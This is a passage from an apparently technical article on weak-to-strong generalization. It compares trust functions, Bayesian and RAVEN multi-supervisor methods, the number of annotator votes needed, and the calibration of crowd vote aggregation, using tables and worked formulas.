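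The other option is to ask several people, and most multi-annotator datasets already contain several people's answers. However, entropy then measures disagreement between annotators, who often disagree for reasons other than error. An item on which 90% of annotators share a misconception has an entropy of 0.33, while one on which 60% are right and 40% are wrong has an entropy of 0.67. The filter would favour the first item, although only the second has the right majority label.

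Asking the same question several times also costs far more with people than with small models. A budget of 10,000 judgements allows one vote on each of 10,000 items, or five votes on each of 2,000. Filtering out half of the 2,000 leaves 1,000 training items.

### Reading reliability from inside the teacher

*Trust Functions* avoids repeated questions by using the small model's hidden states. The method has four steps:

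1. The small model, or teacher, answers questions from a dataset with gold labels, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict those marks from the teacher's last layer at the moment it finishes its answer.
3. The teacher labels new, unlabelled questions, and the trust function gives each label a probability of being right.
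4. The student trains only on the labels with the highest probabilities.

A trust function can be trained on one dataset and used on another if both have the same format. One trained on MMLU worked on five other sets of multiple-choice questions, but it worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess.

The next table compares ways of choosing which weak labels to train on. The teacher for OLMo 2 13B was a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and the teacher for Qwen3 14B was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The multiple-choice scores are averages over the five question sets.

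| Labels used for training | OLMo 2 13B, multiple choice | Qwen3 14B, multiple choice | Qwen3 14B, chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.7% | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Highest probability from the teacher | 75.1% | 85.7% | 37.5% |
| Highest confidence stated by the teacher | – | – | 33.4% |
| Two teachers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% | – |
| Trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Gold labels | 81.2% | 87.0% | 39.9% |

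The paper describes several of these results as "near-lossless", meaning the student did about as well as one trained on the same number of gold labels. The paper measures progress from the student's score before training, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's score. OLMo 2 13B scored 73.8% before training, so by the paper's measure random selection recovered only 12% of the possible gain and the trust function recovered 96%. The supervisor scored 43.1%, so the corresponding PGR values are 0.83 and 0.99. PGR is high even for random selection because the student was already far better than its supervisor before training.

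The best and worst results were both in chess. Qwen3 14B did better with the trust function than with gold labels, even though its teacher solved only 6.9% of puzzles. OLMo 2 13B reached 41.5%, compared with 54.5% with gold labels.

Trust functions also tend to select easier puzzles, as a filter based on human agreement probably would. To test whether this explained the gains, the researchers trained students on random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty as the selected ones. This recovered most of the gain for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, but Qwen3 14B scored only 35.9%. Selecting easy items is therefore a poor substitute for selecting correct labels when the student is strong.

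### What could replace the hidden states?

*Trust Functions* leaves noisy human labels to future work. People have no hidden states for a researcher to read, but in principle the method doesn't depend on them. With some gold-labelled items, a researcher could mark each person's votes right or wrong and train a model to predict the marks from whatever else the dataset records, such as stated confidence, response time or agreement with other annotators.

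Stated confidence worked badly for small models. On chess puzzles, selecting by confidence did worse than random selection for Qwen3 14B but better for the 4-billion-parameter student (31.8% against 27.0%). That is weak evidence about people, who may be better than a tiny model at knowing when they are guessing. In a 2022 study that Kohli cites, Collins, Bhatt and Weller asked individual annotators to give probabilities for an image's possible labels instead of choosing one. Models trained on these probabilities did about as well as models trained on single labels from many more people, although each answer took longer to collect. Confidence will not reveal misconceptions, though, because people usually feel sure of them.

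Response time is simple to record but ambiguous. A fast answer may mean that the item was easy or that the annotator didn't read it. Aroyo and colleagues used suspiciously fast answers as a sign of carelessness and excluded whole raters from DICES on that basis. This check doesn't show whether response time predicts which of a careful rater's labels are wrong.

There is stronger evidence for using agreement among annotators. In VariErr, whether other annotators approved of a label's explanation was a better guide to errors than how many annotators chose the label. Explanations take time to write and judge, but people can supply them, unlike a small classifier.

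### Several models standing in for several people

Some researchers train the student on labels from several small models, partly to imitate the variety of human opinion. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat each weak model's label as a sample of a wider population's views and train the student to estimate those views.

Their student gives each option a positive number *a*ₖ instead of a probability. Together, these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible split of opinion is. The values (6, 2) and (60, 20) both imply an average split of 75% to 25%, but the second pair expresses much more certainty about it. If a weak model chooses option *k*, the main part of the loss is

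log(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …) − log *a*ₖ

For (6, 2), the first term of the loss is log(8/6) ≈ 0.29 if the weak model chooses the first option and log(8/2) ≈ 1.39 if it chooses the second. The values (60, 20) give the same losses, so this term doesn't determine how certain the student should be. That certainty depends on a second term, which penalises strong evidence for an answer that the label contradicts. Cui and colleagues also weight each option by the probability the weak model gave it and add their own version of the confidence loss.

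Human votes have no such probabilities. If every annotator counts equally, the main part of the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy on the label distribution, and only the second term distinguishes the method from training on soft labels. The tasks also don't fit the motivation well, because they have right answers and so don't test the method on opinions that reasonably differ. The classification experiments use SciQ, and the generation experiments extract details such as restaurant names from commands to a home assistant.

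RAVEN, introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, learns which weak models to rely on. It is meant for cases where the supervisors label unfamiliar material. When the researchers moved from ordinary photographs to corrupted ones, plain training left the student worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption.

RAVEN first trains the student only on items where all the weak models agree. It then trains on all items, using a weighted average of the weak models' outputs as the label, and alternates between updating the student and the averaging weights. In most cases, the most accurate weak model ended up with the largest weight, although RAVEN uses no gold labels. The researchers report gains of more than 30% over the best alternatives under such shifts.

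This may not work with people. For a fixed student, the training loss is lowest when all the weight goes to the supervisor whose labels the student predicts best. That may well be the most accurate supervisor if they are all models trained on gold labels, but among crowdworkers it could be someone who gives every conversation the same label, because constant labels are the easiest to predict. Starting with items that raters agree on and removing careless raters beforehand both reduce this risk.

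A student that shares a popular misconception would also be better at predicting the labels of annotators who hold it than of those who don't. Li and Cai proved that unlabelled data can't rule this out. On subjective tasks, low weights may just remove a minority's views.

RAVEN also needs to know who gave each label, so it could use DICES-350 but not ChaosNLI.

A larger doubt is that several models may not disagree in the way several people do. The RAVEN paper says that models trained from different random seeds "represent human annotators with diverse backgrounds", but the studies it cites show only that different seeds make networks diverse, not that the networks vary as people do. It also tries different architectures and training data. But even Li and colleagues' panel of 32 separate language models was equivalent to only about 2.3 human votes on MultiNLI items. A method that works on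 a panel of similar models may therefore fail on a crowd whose members read the same item differently.

### How many annotators are enough?

A small model can give a probability for every option in a single pass. A multi-annotator dataset provides a distribution of human labels instead, and the quality of that distribution depends on the number of votes. Kohli measured how many votes are enough by training models on random subsets of the votes in ChaosNLI.

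He measured how closely each model matched the annotators' split (KL divergence) and whether it was most uncertain on the items that divided them most (entropy correlation). In the table, 0% represents a model trained on the majority label and 100% represents one trained on all the votes (100 per item for ChaosNLI and 58 for DICES-990).

| Votes per item | ChaosNLI, KL divergence | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES-990, KL divergence | DICES-990, entropy correlation |
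|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Ten votes are therefore nearly enough to match the split, but identifying contested items takes 20 to 50 votes. KL divergence depends mostly on the size of the largest group, which a few votes estimate well, while entropy also depends on the smaller groups. The entropy of three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100.

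Ten votes are more useful after a small correction that adds a third of a vote to each of the three labels. A count of 7, 3 and 0 then becomes probabilities of 67%, 30% and 3%, so no label gets a probability of zero. With this correction, ten votes gave 99% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 87% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

Label smoothing is a standard way to soften hard labels without collecting extra votes. It spreads a fixed share of each label's probability across all the options. Kohli tried five strengths, and the entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.64 for real label distributions. Smoothing makes every label equally uncertain, so it can't teach the student which items are contested. A small model's probabilities do vary between items, but Kohli didn't test those.

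These figures don't show how many votes a student needs for high accuracy. Even the 0% model learned from the majority of all the votes, and using the full distribution barely changed accuracy. Kohli also used every annotator to decide when to stop training, so a project with only ten votes per item might do somewhat worse. Because the study used the same items throughout, it doesn't show whether extra money is better spent on more votes or more items.

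### Turning votes into probabilities

Burns and colleagues found that their small models' probabilities were usually well calibrated, meaning that labels with a probability of 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. Vote shares often aren't. Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and five annotators are each right 70% of the time, independently. If they split four to one, the vote share is 80%, but the chance that the majority is right is

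0.7⁴ × 0.3 / (0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.3⁴ × 0.7) ≈ 0.93

With a thousand such annotators, the vote share would be close to 70%, but the majority would almost certainly be right. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, as the crowd grows, vote shares become calibrated only if the annotators' average accuracy approaches 100%.

They also tested four ways of combining votes on 39 datasets labelled by people. Dawid–Skene estimates each annotator's typical mistakes along with the true labels. GLAD estimates each annotator's skill and each item's difficulty. CrowdFM is a neural network pretrained on artificial crowds. The table gives the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) in percentage points.

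| Method | Unadjusted | After temperature scaling | Averaged with other methods, then scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Majority votes were underconfident and the other three methods were overconfident. Such methods usually treat annotators' errors as independent given the true label, which is a likely reason for the overconfidence. If ten people share a misconception, the method counts one mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence.

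Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, with *T* chosen on items that have gold labels. It does little for majority votes, partly because a unanimous vote share stays at 100% at any temperature. Singer and colleagues got better results by averaging the vote shares with Dawid–Skene's probabilities before scaling.

Calibration matters most for methods that use the size of the probability. In the confidence loss, for example, a vote share of 0.8 from four of five annotators trains the student toward the majority label less strongly than the 0.93 that would be justified if the annotators were independent. A researcher who replaces a small model with a crowd should therefore calibrate both sets of labels on the same gold-labelled items, or convert both sets to hard labels.

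This advice applies only to items with one right answer. Annotators split evenly on the parachute item, and that 50% reflects how people read the sentence, so moving it toward 0% or 100% would make it less accurate.
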